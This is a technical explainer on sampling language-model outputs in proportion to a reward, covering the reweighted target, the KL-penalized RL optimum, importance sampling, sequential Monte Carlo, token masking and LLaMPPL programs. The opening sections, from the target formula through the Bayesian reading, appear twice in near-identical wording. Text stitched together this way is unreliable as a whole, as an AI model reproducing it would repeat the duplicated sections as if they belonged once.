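# Sampling language model outputs in proportion to reward: sequential Monte Carlo, probabilistic programs and GFlowNet fine-tuning

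## The target: a language model reweighted by a reward

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It generates a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each one from probabilities that depend on the prompt and everything generated so far. The product of those next-token probabilities is the model's probability for the whole text.

People who use a language model usually want something narrower than its raw output: replies without insults, a proof that passes a checker, a sentence that fits between two given sentences. They also want to keep what the model learned in pretraining, including its fluency and the range of things it can come up with. Both wishes fit into one formula, which multiplies the model's probability for each text by a score and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic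 Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, write it this way for a text s:

target(s) = p0(s) × φ(s) / Z, where Z = the sum of p0(s) × φ(s) over all texts s

p0 is the base model, the pretrained language model before any adjustment. The factor φ(s), which is never negative, is the potential. Z is the partition function, and every prompt has its own. Zhao and colleagues use this formula to describe training on human preferences, filling gaps in a text, and searching for a model's rare harmful outputs, where the potential is high for harmful text.

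### Where the potential comes from

The simplest potential is a yes/no constraint, with φ = 1 for texts that satisfy it and φ = 0 for the rest. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Texts with a curse word get probability zero, and all other texts keep their probabilities relative to one another.

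A classifier gives a softer potential. Zhao and colleagues prompt a model with "I bought this" and set φ to a classifier's probability that the resulting review has one star. A review scored 0.9 then gets three times the extra weight of one scored 0.3, and no review is ruled out.

Reward models are trained on human comparisons to give each text a number. That number can be negative, so it is usually exponentiated to give the weight φ(s) = exp(β × r(s)), where r is the reward and β is the reward strength. At β = 0 the target is the base model. At β = 1 each additional point of reward multiplies a text's weight by about 2.7. Zhao and colleagues multiply the reward by β, and the formulas below follow them. Korbak and colleagues and several later papers divide by β instead, so a small β in those papers means a strong reward.

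The base model can also supply the potential. For infilling, φ is the base model's probability of the fixed ending, given the generated middle. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) treats chains of thought the same way, with the question as the fixed beginning, the reasoning as the generated middle, and the known answer as the fixed ending.

In a toy example, each text has two tokens. The first is x (probability 0.8) or y (probability 0.2) and the second is 1 or 2, so there are four possible texts.

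| Text | Base probability | Potential | Product | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.278 |
| x2 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.167 |
| y1 | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.333 |
| y2 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.222 |

The products sum to Z = 1.8, and dividing by 1.8 gives the last column. The probability that an output starts with y is 20% under the base model and 55.6% under the target. A pure reward maximizer would always return y2, which has the highest potential, but y2 is third most likely under the target because the base model gives it such a low probability.

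### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, and the potential is the likelihood, the probability that a given text counts as "good". The target is then the posterior, the distribution of texts from the base model given that they are good. Z is the probability that a random text from the base model is good. For a yes/no constraint, this is the fraction of the base model's texts that satisfy it.

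Reading the potential as a likelihood requires it to lie between 0 and 1, because a likelihood is a probability. For an exponentiated reward, this means the reward can never be positive. The toy potentials of 4 and 8 are too large, but dividing all four potentials by 8 brings them into range and leaves the target unchanged, with Z falling from 1.8 to 0.225. In a real problem, this rescaling requires knowing the largest potential, which is unknown for an arbitrary reward model over all possible texts. The reweighting formula itself also works with potentials above 1.

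I think the Bayesian view's more useful contribution in practice is that it separates choosing the target from sampling from it. A bad output can therefore come from a potential that failed to capture what people wanted or a sampler that failed to match the target.

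## The target: a language model reweighted by a reward

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It generates a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities that depend on the prompt and on everything generated so far. The model's probability for the whole text is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn.

People who use a language model usually want something narrower than its raw output: replies without insults, a proof that passes a checker, a sentence that fits between two given sentences. They also want to keep what the model learned in pretraining, including its fluency and the range of things it can come up with. Both wishes fit into one formula, which multiplies the model's probability for each text by a score and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic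 Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, write it this way for a text s:

target(s) = p0(s) × φ(s) / Z, where Z = the sum of p0(s) × φ(s) over all texts s

Here p0 is the pretrained base model, the nonnegative factor φ(s) is the potential, and Z is the partition function, which has a separate value for each prompt. Zhao and colleagues use this formula to describe training on human preferences, filling gaps in a text, and searching for a model's rare harmful outputs, where the potential is high for harmful text.

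### Where the potential comes from

The simplest potential is a yes/no constraint, with φ = 1 for texts that satisfy it and φ = 0 for the rest. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Texts with a curse word get probability zero, and all other texts keep their relative probabilities.

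A classifier supplies a softer potential. Zhao and colleagues prompt a model with "I bought this" and set φ to a classifier's probability that the resulting review has one star. If two reviews are equally likely under the model and the classifier gives them 0.9 and 0.3, the first gets three times the weight of the second, but both keep nonzero weight.

Reward models are trained on human comparisons to give each text a score, which can be negative, but a weight cannot be. The standard solution is to use the weight φ(s) = exp(β × r(s)), where r is the reward and β is the reward strength. At β = 0 the target is just the base model, and at β = 1 each additional point of reward multiplies a text's weight by about 2.7. Zhao and colleagues multiply the reward by β, and the formulas below follow them, but Korbak and colleagues and several later papers divide by β, so a smaller β in those papers gives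 the reward a stronger effect.

The base model can also supply the potential. For infilling, φ is the base model's probability of the fixed ending, given the generated middle. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) treats chain-of-thought reasoning as infilling, with the question as the fixed beginning, the reasoning as the generated middle and the known answer as the fixed ending.

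In a toy case with two tokens, the first is x (probability 0.8) or y (probability 0.2) and the second is 1 or 2, so only four texts are possible.

| Text | Base probability | Potential | Product | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.278 |
| x2 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.167 |
| y1 | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.333 |
| y2 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.222 |

The products sum to Z = 1.8, and dividing by 1.8 gives the last column. The probability of starting with y rises from 20% under the base model to 55.6% under the target. The text y2 has the highest potential but is only the third most likely under the target, because the base model gives it such a low probability. A pure reward maximizer would always return y2.

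### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior over texts, and the potential is the likelihood, the probability that a given text counts as "good". The target is then the posterior, the distribution of the base model's texts given that they are good. Z is the probability that a random text from the base model is good. For a yes/no constraint, this is the rate at which the base model's samples satisfy the constraint.

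Treating the potential as a likelihood requires it to lie between 0 and 1, because a likelihood is a probability. If the potential is an exponentiated reward, the reward can therefore never be positive. The toy potentials of 4 and 8 are too large. Dividing all four potentials by 8 fixes this and leaves the target unchanged, while Z falls from 1.8 to 0.225. In a real problem, this rescaling requires knowing the largest potential, which nobody knows for an arbitrary reward model over all possible texts. The reweighting formula works whether or not the potentials lie between 0 and 1.

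Korbak and colleagues use this view to separate the problem of choosing the target from the problem of sampling from it. A bad output can therefore arise because the potential failed to capture what people wanted or because the sampler failed to match the target.

### Cheap to score, hard to sample

Scoring a finished text against the target takes little computation. One forward pass through the base model gives the probabilities of all the text's tokens in parallel, and one call to the classifier or reward model gives the potential. Generation, by contrast, has to produce tokens one at a time, and *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to speed up training. Comparing two texts doesn't require Z, which cancels in the ratio of their probabilities.

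Drawing a text from the target is another matter. A left-to-right sampler needs the target's own next-token probabilities, and these are

target(next token, given the text so far) ∝ p0(next token, given the text so far) × average potential of the completions after that token

The average is over every way the base model might finish the text, which is easy to compute in the toy case. After x, the potential is always 1. After y, the base model continues with 1 (potential 4) three times in four and with 2 (potential 8) otherwise, so the average is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. The first token therefore has weight 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for x and 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 for y, which gives y the same probability as before, 1.0 / 1.8 = 55.6%. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to come, the average has about 10^94 terms.

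A sampler that ignores the future and reweights only where the potential is already visible samples from the wrong distribution. In the toy case, such a sampler draws the first token from the base model and corrects only the second. After y, it picks 1 with probability 0.6, just as the target does, but it starts with y only 20% of the time, less often than the target. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, argue that practical systems for constrained generation generally have a bias of this kind. The outputs often satisfy the constraint but have the wrong probabilities, and users generally can't tell which valid texts the system never produces.

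An algorithm can sometimes compute the sum without visiting every term. Conditioning on a fixed opening is trivial, since the model continues from it. For finite-state Markov models, where the distribution of the future depends only on a bounded summary of the past, dynamic programming solves the problem exactly. Pachet and Roy prove that no algorithm can compute the sum efficiently in general unless some counting problems widely believed to be hard can also be solved efficiently. They construct a model that writes m random bits, treats them as true/false values for the variables of a logical formula, and stops immediately if the formula is true. Otherwise it writes one more symbol before stopping. Counting the end symbol, the probability that the output has length exactly m + 1 equals the number of solutions to the formula divided by 2^m. Computing the probability of a given output length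 can therefore require counting a formula's solutions, which is #P-hard.

That result rules out a general, exact and fast sampling method. It covers the worst case, using a model constructed to make sampling hard, so it doesn't show that one-star reviews are hard to sample from an ordinary language model. Good approximations may still be possible.

### Why reinforcement learning has the same optimum

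The usual way to put a reward into a language model is reinforcement learning (RL), which generates texts, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring texts more likely. If the only objective is to maximize average reward, the optimum puts all the probability on the best-scoring text or texts. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would occur even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences exactly.

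Practitioners therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the base model. They measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where KL(q, p) is the average of log(q(s)/p(s)) over texts s drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For a trained model q the objective becomes

J(q) = average reward under q − (1/β) × KL(q, p0)

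To find the optimum, write out the divergence from q to the target with φ = exp(β × r):

KL(q, target) = KL(q, p0) − β × (average reward under q) + log Z = log Z − β × J(q)

Rearranged, J(q) = (log Z − KL(q, target)) / β. Since Z doesn't depend on q, raising J is the same as lowering KL(q, target), and J is highest when q = target. Korbak and colleagues derive this using a standard bound from Bayesian statistics. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives the short version above and adds that the equivalence still holds when q is restricted to a limited family, such as the models a particular network can express. The best q is then the member of the family closest to the target.

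In the toy example with β = 1, the rewards are the logarithms of the potentials, which are 0, 0, 1.39 and 2.08. The base model has J = 0.31. Always returning y2 gives the full reward of 2.08, but the penalty is log 20, about 3.00, so J = −0.92. The target has J = log 1.8, about 0.59, and no other distribution does better.

Korbak and colleagues also claim that RL is the wrong formal framework for fine-tuning language models. Their evidence is that reward maximization degenerates without the divergence term, while generative distributional control, a fine-tuning method that minimizes a divergence and isn't equivalent to RL, gets comparable results. The algebra is solid, but this larger claim is more debatable. Dymetman cites recent work that drops the divergence penalty for long chains of reasoning, on the grounds that it is too conservative. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their view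 doesn't yet explain why reward in preference training grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and that it offers little help in choosing settings such as β.

### Two directions of divergence

KL divergence isn't symmetric, and each direction is sensitive to a different way the sampler can miss the target. Reverse KL, the quantity in the derivation above, is KL(sampler, target). It is large when the sampler produces texts that are very unlikely under the target. Forward KL is KL(target, sampler), and it is large when the sampler rarely or never produces texts that are likely under the target.

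| Sampler for the toy case | Starts with y | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Correct second token only | 20% | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Correct proportions after each first token, but x only once in 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.58 | 2.38 |
| Always y2 | 100% | 1.50 | infinite |

The shortcut from earlier barely improves on the base model in either direction of KL. The sampler in the third row almost never produces the x texts, which make up 44% of the target. If it dropped them completely, its reverse KL would rise only from 0.58 to 0.59, while its forward KL would go from 2.38 to infinity.

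RL minimizes the reverse KL largely because doing so requires samples only from the model being trained. The forward KL requires samples from the target, which are hard to get. Ordinary supervised training has samples from its target in its dataset, so the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) classes it as forward KL, which tends to spread the model over all the main kinds of text (modes) in the data.

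With yes/no targets, reverse KL is the problem instead. A standard language model gives every text a nonzero probability, including invalid texts, to which the target gives zero. Its reverse KL to the target is therefore infinite, even if it rarely produces invalid texts. Dymetman points out that forward KL remains usable in this case.

The usual claim that reverse KL "seeks modes" and forward KL "covers" them needs care in RL, because the KL penalty in J compares the model with p0, not with the target, and helps define the target. According to the abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, when the penalty is weak and all correct answers receive equal rewards, KL penalties in both directions tend to specify concentrated targets. Even a perfect sampler would then produce concentrated outputs.

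### Paying per sample or paying in training

One way to sample the target is to leave the base model unchanged and do extra computation on every request. The simplest such method is rejection sampling, which draws a text from the base model, keeps it with probability φ divided by the largest possible φ, and otherwise starts again. The resulting samples are exact. In the toy case the sampler keeps 22.5% of drafts, so each sample takes about 4.4 drafts on average. The number of drafts rises steeply when high-reward texts are rare. For children's stories that a classifier rates more than 99% likely to be toxic, Zhao and colleagues report that a single exact sample can take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Particle methods reduce the wasted computation by running several partial texts in parallel and dropping the unpromising ones early.

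The alternative is amortized inference, which means training a model once so that ordinary generation produces samples from the target. RL with a KL penalty is one form of it. Hu and colleagues use another, generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which train a policy to produce each text with probability proportional to its reward. Training takes a lot of compute, but afterwards drawing a sample takes no more than generating any other text from the model.

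Access to the weights often determines whether to sample or train. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, apply the same target to agents, with whole sequences of interactions in place of texts. They observe that when a proprietary model is available only through an interface, it is still possible to sample from the posterior but not to update the prior. Their particle method also approaches the exact target as the number of particles grows. Training has no such guarantee, because the network may be unable to represent the target. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) makes the underlying point that the chain rule of probability splits every distribution into next-token probabilities but does not determine how hard it is to sample from them.

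## Sequential Monte Carlo: weighting and resampling partial texts

Importance sampling keeps and weights every draft, including those that rejection sampling would discard, so it doesn't require knowing the largest possible potential. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) also weights unfinished texts, so it can drop a bad draft before generating the rest of it.

### Importance sampling

The method needs a proposal q, which can be any distribution that is easy to draw from. The sampler draws N complete texts from q and gives each text s the weight

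w(s) = p0(s) × φ(s) / q(s)

The numerator is the unnormalized target, so computing the weight doesn't require Z. If the proposal is the base model, p0 cancels and the weight is the potential. The sampler outputs one of the N drafts, chosen with probability proportional to its weight.

Suppose four draws from the base model in the two-token example are x1, x1, x2 and y1. Their weights are 1, 1, 1 and 4, so the sampler returns y1 with probability 4/7, or 57%. The average weight, 7/4 = 1.75, estimates Z, whose true value is 1.8.

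This estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is exactly Z. A text s is sampled with probability q(s) and contributes p0(s) × φ(s) / q(s), so q cancels and the sum over all texts is Z. This requires q to give nonzero probability to every text that the target does.

The text that the sampler returns has a weaker guarantee. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, prove that the distribution of this text approaches the target as N grows but is biased at any finite N. In the toy case, the returned text should start with y 55.6% of the time. With one draw, the sampler is just the base model, and the text starts with y 20% of the time. This rises to 30% with two draws, 40% with four and about 55% with 100.

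Chan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of draws importance sampling needs grows exponentially with the forward KL, KL(target, proposal). For a yes/no constraint with the base model as proposal, the forward KL is log(1/Z). Its exponential is 1/Z, which is also the average number of drafts that rejection sampling needs, so importance sampling with this proposal doesn't help with rare events. If one text in 100,000 satisfies the constraint, 100 drafts will almost certainly all have weight zero.

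### Effective sample size

When a few drafts have most of the weight, the others contribute little. The effective sample size measures the loss as the number of equally weighted samples that the weighted set is worth. Liu and Chen introduced it in 1998, according to *vSMC* (2013), a paper on SMC software. *Variance Reduction of Resampling for Sequential Monte Carlo* (2023) gives both the definition and the estimate that people compute in practice:

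ESS = N / (1 + variance of w/Z) ≈ (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The estimate equals N when all weights are equal and 1 when a single draft has all the weight.

In the toy case, the average squared weight under the base model is 6.4 and Z² is 3.24. Z² divided by the average squared weight is 0.51, so a draw from the base model is worth about half a draw from the target. The weights of the four draws above give a higher figure, 49/19 = 2.58 effective samples or 0.64 per draw, because none of the four is y2, the text with weight 8. Four draws miss y2 81% of the time. A high effective sample size can therefore mean that the proposal is good, or that the sampler hasn't yet drawn the texts that would make the weights uneven.

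Long texts make the problem much worse. If a 20-token text consists of ten independent copies of the toy problem, with their potentials multiplied together, the effective fractions multiply too. Since 0.506 to the tenth power is about 0.0011, 1,000 complete drafts have an effective sample size of about one. Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön (2019), in *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo*, call this weight degeneracy and note that the variance of importance sampling generally grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. In their demonstration with five samples, nearly all the weight ends up on one sample after only six steps.

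### Extend, weight, resample

SMC dates from the early 1990s, when researchers used it under the name "particle filter" to track a hidden state from a stream of measurements. For language models, the particles are N partial texts that grow in parallel. The user supplies a proposal for the next token and a series of targets γ1, γ2, …, γT, where γt gives an unnormalized score to every partial text of t tokens. The last, γT, must be the real target, p0(s) × φ(s). Naesseth and colleagues stress that the others matter only insofar as they help approximate it.

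Each round has three steps:

1. Each particle draws its next token from the proposal q.
2. The sampler computes an incremental weight for each particle, wt = γt(text with the new token) / (γt−1(text before it) × q(new token, given the text before it)).
3. The sampler draws N particles from the current N, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight, and then resets the weights to be equal.

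Step 2 divides by the old text's score because earlier rounds have already accounted for it. That leaves only the change in score and the probability of drawing the new token to correct for. After the last token, the sampler can pick one text in proportion to its final weight, as in importance sampling.

The toy case needs one intermediate target, for the first token. The ideal choice is the first-token weight from the previous section, γ1(x) = 0.8 and γ1(y) = 1.0, which includes the average future potential, 1 after x and 5 after y. Suppose four particles draw x, x, x and y from the base model. Their weights are 1, 1, 1 and 5, which average 2. Resampling fills each of the four places with the y particle with probability 5/8, so a typical result is x, y, y, y. Suppose these particles then become x1, y1, y1 and y2. The second weight is each text's potential divided by the average included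 in its first weight, which gives 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.6, with an average of 1.05. The estimate of Z is the product of the two averages, 2 × 1.05 = 2.1.

Resampling helps over many steps. Suppose that, in the text with ten copies of the toy problem, the sampler can score each copy as soon as it is complete and then resamples. With 1,000 particles, the standard deviation of the estimate of Z is about 10% of Z, compared with about 95% for importance sampling with 1,000 complete drafts.

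### Why the estimate of Z is unbiased

A short induction shows that multiplying the rounds' average weights gives the right answer on average, even though the rounds depend on each other. Let Ẑt be the product of the average weights up to round t, and let share(s) be the fraction of round t's total weight on particles whose text is s. The claim is that Ẑt × share(s), averaged over many runs, equals γt(s) for every partial text s.

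In round 1, Ẑ1 × share(s) is the total weight on s divided by N. Each particle draws s with probability q(s) and then has weight γ1(s) / q(s), so the average of Ẑ1 × share(s) over many runs is γ1(s).

Now suppose the claim holds for round t. Resampling gives each text, on average, a fraction of the N places equal to its share, so the averages don't change. A particle with text s then draws token v with probability q(v | s). The average for the longer text sv becomes

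γt(s) × q(v | s) × γt+1(sv) / (γt(s) × q(v | s)) = γt+1(sv)

and the claim holds for round t+1. At the final length the shares add up to 1 and the scores γT(s) add up to Z, so the average of ẐT is Z.

The argument works for any number of particles. *Efficient Sequential Monte-Carlo Samplers for Bayesian Inference* (2015) states the same result, provided that the resampling scheme is unbiased, meaning that a particle's expected number of copies is proportional to its weight. The proposal and the intermediate targets must also give nonzero values to every partial text that can lead to a text in the target, but the result holds however poor they are otherwise. Zhao and colleagues reach the same conclusion by treating the whole run, including every resampling choice, as a single draw in a much larger importance sampling problem.

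An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. For example, an estimator that returns 0 in 999 of every 1,000 runs and 1,000 × Z in the other is unbiased. Bad intermediate targets leave the average correct but can make individual runs useless.

### When the reward arrives only at the end

Many reward models score only complete replies. With no information about the reward before the last token, the natural intermediate target is the base model's own probability for the partial text. If the base model is also the proposal, the incremental weight is

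wt = p0(text with the new token) / (p0(text before it) × p0(new token, given the text before it)) = 1

Every particle has weight 1 until the last token, when its weight becomes φ. Without resampling, this is importance sampling, as Zhao and colleagues point out. Resampling makes it worse, because the sampler then deletes and copies particles at random.

The toy case is small enough to calculate the size of these effects. The table gives the standard deviation of the four-particle estimate of Z, whose true value is 1.8. Every SMC sampler in the table resamples after the first token and draws the second token from the base model.

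| Method | Intermediate target for the first token | Proposal for the first token | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | none | base model | 0.89 |
| SMC | base probability | base model | 1.13 |
| SMC | base probability × average future potential | base model | 0.85 |
| SMC | base probability × average future potential | proportional to that target | 0.23 |

Even a perfect intermediate target barely helps if the base model still proposes the first token. In 41% of runs, none of the four particles starts with y, and resampling can't add one because it only copies existing particles. Most of the gain comes from drawing the first token in proportion to the intermediate target. Chan et al. and Zhao et al. both prove that this kind of proposal minimizes the variance of the round's weights.

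Some targets provide information before the text is complete. Chan and colleagues combine several language models, or several prompts for one model, into a single target. Each model can score any partial text, so the weights change at every token. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, write constraints as programs that can check a text as it grows. Naesseth and colleagues compare two series of targets that end at the same distribution, one that adds each piece of evidence as it becomes available and one that adds all the evidence at the last step. They expect the first to be more accurate in many cases.

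When only complete texts have a reward, weighting a partial text requires an estimate of its average future potential. Zhao and colleagues train twist functions to estimate this. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates it during generation by sampling a few continuations.

### Particles with the same ancestor

Resampling evens out the weights by replacing low-weight particles with copies of high-weight ones. In the worked example, three of the four particles after resampling were copies of a single y draw. Copies can later diverge because each draws its own next token, but their shared opening doesn't change.

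With repeated resampling, every particle eventually descends from one early partial text, a problem called particle impoverishment or path degeneracy. Suppose 16 particles have equal weights and the sampler resamples with replacement after every token. In each round, any two particles have the same parent with probability 1/16. After 100 rounds, the probability that they still have separate ancestors in the first round is (15/16)^100, or about 0.16%. Uneven weights make this happen faster. A user who asks for 16 different answers may get 16 endings to one opening, and if that opening contains a mistake, no later resampling step can remove it.

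Effective sample size doesn't detect duplicate particles. Right after resampling, all the weights are equal, so the formula gives N even if all N particles contain the same text.

### Resampling less often, and with less noise

The simplest remedy is to resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, such as a fraction of N. Until then, each particle's incremental weights multiply together. *A review of sequential Monte Carlo methods for real-time disease modeling* (2024) recommends this because resampling at every step can reduce diversity. Chan and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9 × N with ten particles, so fairly mild unevenness in the weights triggers resampling. In the worked example, the first-round weights of 1, 1, 1 and 5 give an effective sample size of 2.29 out of 4, or 57%, which would trigger resampling at a threshold of 0.9 but not at 0.5. If the reward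 arrives only at the end and the base model is the proposal, resampling never triggers before the last token, and SMC becomes importance sampling.

A sampler can also extend particles by more than one token between checks. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues use blocks of 512 tokens for mathematics, so resampling can happen at most six times in a 3,072-token answer.

How the sampler makes the copies also matters. Multinomial resampling, which draws N times independently, adds noise, so even with 16 equally weighted particles, each has a 36% chance of disappearing. Systematic resampling lays the normalized weights end to end along a line of length 1 and takes the particles at N evenly spaced points, all shifted by the same random amount. With ten particles, one that has 30% of the weight gets exactly three copies, and one with 25% gets two or three. If the weights are equal, every particle survives.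 The disease-modeling review reports that alternatives to multinomial resampling, including systematic resampling, generally work better in practice.

*Graphical model inference* (2019) shows that the estimate of Z stays unbiased when the sampler resamples only below a threshold, because a skipped round is equivalent to low-variance resampling in which every particle has probability 1/N. Each particle is then copied exactly once and keeps its weight, so the usual proof applies unchanged.

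### Resampling without replacement

Language models have a finite vocabulary, which makes another remedy possible. Lew and colleagues extend each unfinished particle K times, with a separate random draw each time, and then reduce the enlarged set to N without choosing any extension twice. Their procedure is similar to one that Fearnhead and Clifford published in 2003. When each extension is a single token, a particle's K draws all come from the same next-token distribution, so they need only one pass through the model.

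The cut has to preserve each extension's expected weight. Suppose four extensions have normalized weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and two have to survive. The algorithm chooses c so that the values min(1, c × weight) add up to 2, which gives c = 2.5. The heaviest extension has c × weight above 1, so it always survives and keeps its weight of 0.6. One of the other three survives, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and its new weight is 1/c = 0.4. The extension that started at 0.2 therefore has an expected weight of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the other two likewise keep their expected weights of 0.1. Lew and colleagues report that the estimate of Z remains unbiased and that the samples still approach the target as N grows.

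This keeps a heavy particle from filling the whole set with copies of itself at one step. But two extensions of the same text can still draw the same next token, and often will when the model is confident. Over several rounds, extensions of one good text can also crowd out all the others, leaving the particles with a single ancestor.

### Markov chain moves after resampling

Neither of these remedies changes a token that a particle already has. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods can, because they make repeated random changes to a sample, with an acceptance rule that leaves a chosen distribution unchanged. In the usual version, Metropolis–Hastings, the sampler takes a particle s, proposes a changed text s′ from a distribution Q, and accepts it with probability

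min(1, γ(s′) × Q(s | s′) / (γ(s) × Q(s′ | s)))

If the sampler rejects the change, the particle stays as it was. After resampling, these moves turn identical copies into different texts without changing the target distribution.

In the toy case, suppose a particle holds y1 and the move redraws the second token from the base model. The base probabilities cancel, so the acceptance probability is min(1, 8/4) = 1 for a change from y1 to y2 and 4/8 = 0.5 for a change back. The base model proposes y2 a quarter of the time and y1 three quarters of the time. Under the target, the flow from y1 to y2 is 0.333 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.083, and the flow back is 0.222 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.083. The flows are equal, so the move leaves the target proportions unchanged.

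A move that redraws only the end of a text doesn't change the shared opening. Changing an early token usually means redrawing everything after it, which requires generating more tokens, and the sampler may then reject the result.

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues apply moves only to duplicates with a low reward, redrawing the last block from the same prefix. This puts the computation where it seems most useful, but it departs from the standard method in two ways. First, a particle can move from low reward to high reward but not back, so the flows don't balance. Second, the moves and the weights target different distributions. Both include the reward, but the weights use a target that sharpens each next-token distribution separately, while the moves use one that raises the probability of the whole text to a power. They note that these targets are not identical in general. The guarantee that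 SMC approaches its target as N grows therefore doesn't carry over to this version, even if it finds more correct answers.

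## Constraints written as probabilistic programs

Much of the software that forces a language model to produce valid output uses token masking. Before generating each token, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the constraint to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities and samples from them. Masking needs only one draft, which almost always satisfies the constraint, but this procedure doesn't sample from the model's distribution conditioned on the constraint.

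Lew and colleagues show the problem with masking by giving a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model the prompt "The Fed says" and allowing no word longer than five letters. One completion was "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". The mask allowed "mortg" because it has five letters, but then blocked every token that would finish "mortgage".

Masking tokens that break the constraint can make some texts much more common than they should be. Suppose a text can start with A or B, which are equally likely under the base model. After A, 1% of the base model's completions satisfy the constraint, and after B, 50% do. In the target distribution, A has weight 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 and B has weight 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so 2% of outputs should start with A and 98% with B. Neither token breaks the constraint by itself, so masking still picks each of them half the time. Texts that start with A therefore appear about 25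 times too often, and in these texts the mask forces continuations that are very unlikely under the base model.

Beam search keeps the most probable partial texts and extends them all. This avoids some dead ends, but beam search looks for the single most probable text, which is often very short. With a large beam, Lew and colleagues got the one-word completion "no", which has a log probability of −11.74, or a probability of about 1 in 125,000. Long completions are far more likely as a group, but there are so many of them that each is less likely than "no". More computation makes beam search better at finding such short texts, whereas it brings a sampler closer to the target distribution.

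### The weight that corrects a mask

The correction uses the total probability that the base model gave to the allowed tokens at each step, which masking already computes. Masking divides each allowed token's probability by this total. The product of the totals over all steps is the draft's importance weight, which reverses these divisions.

In the example, suppose the second token determines whether the text satisfies the constraint. Both first tokens are allowed, so the first total is 1. The second total is 0.01 after A and 0.5 after B. If a sampler makes many masked drafts and picks one in proportion to its weight, it picks a draft starting with A 0.01 / 0.51 = 2% of the time, which is the correct rate.

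A single draft still starts with A 50% of the time, because there is no other draft to weigh it against. This rate falls to 26% with two drafts, 8.6% with four and 2.6% with ten.

### Feynman-Kac Transformer models

Lew and colleagues use a general format for tasks like this, which they call a Feynman-Kac Transformer model, after formulae in a 2004 book by Pierre Del Moral. It has three parts:

- a start string s0, which is often empty
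- an extension rule Mt(new text | old text), which adds to the text at random using a language model
- a potential Gt(old text, new text), a non-negative score for that extension

The extension rule runs repeatedly until the text contains an end marker. The model then defines this target:

target(s) ∝ (probability that the extension rules produce s) × G1 × G2 × … × GT

If the extension rule Mt is the base model's ordinary next-token draw and the potentials Gt multiply to φ(s), the program has the same target as in the first section. SMC applies directly, since each round extends the particles with Mt and weights them with Gt.

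Several models can have the same target. A hard constraint can take either of these forms:

| Version | Extension rule | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Check afterwards | Draw the next token from the base model | 1 if some valid text begins this way, otherwise 0 |
| Mask and correct | Draw from the allowed tokens only, with rescaled probabilities | Total base probability of the allowed tokens |

If an allowed token has base probability p and all allowed tokens have total probability L, the first version contributes p × 1 and the second contributes (p / L) × L, which is also p. Setting the second potential to 1 would bring back the distortion, even though the mask already enforces the constraint.

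The two versions differ in how many particles they waste. At the second token of the A/B example, the first version loses 99% of the particles that start with A and half of those that start with B. The second version keeps them all and gives them unequal weights. Lew and colleagues' rule of thumb is to choose the parts so that the potential varies as little as possible across particles.

An extension can also be longer than one token. To fill gaps in a template, the rule generates a random number of tokens and then appends the next fixed fragment. It generates h tokens with probability 1/2^(h+1), which favors short gaps. To correct for this, the potential is the base model's probability of the fixed fragment multiplied by 2^(h+1). Leaving out this factor keeps the preference for short gaps, which a user may want.

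### A LLaMPPL program for two prompts

LLaMPPL is Lew and colleagues' Python library for writing these models as short programs. A programmer writes a function called `step`, which extends one text, and the library runs SMC over many copies of it. Three commands affect a particle's weight:

- `sample` draws from a distribution. If the programmer supplies a separate proposal, it draws from that and multiplies the weight by the ratio of the two probabilities.
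- `observe` multiplies the weight by the probability that a distribution gives to a value that is already fixed.
- `condition` multiplies the weight by 1 if a statement is true and by 0 if it is false.

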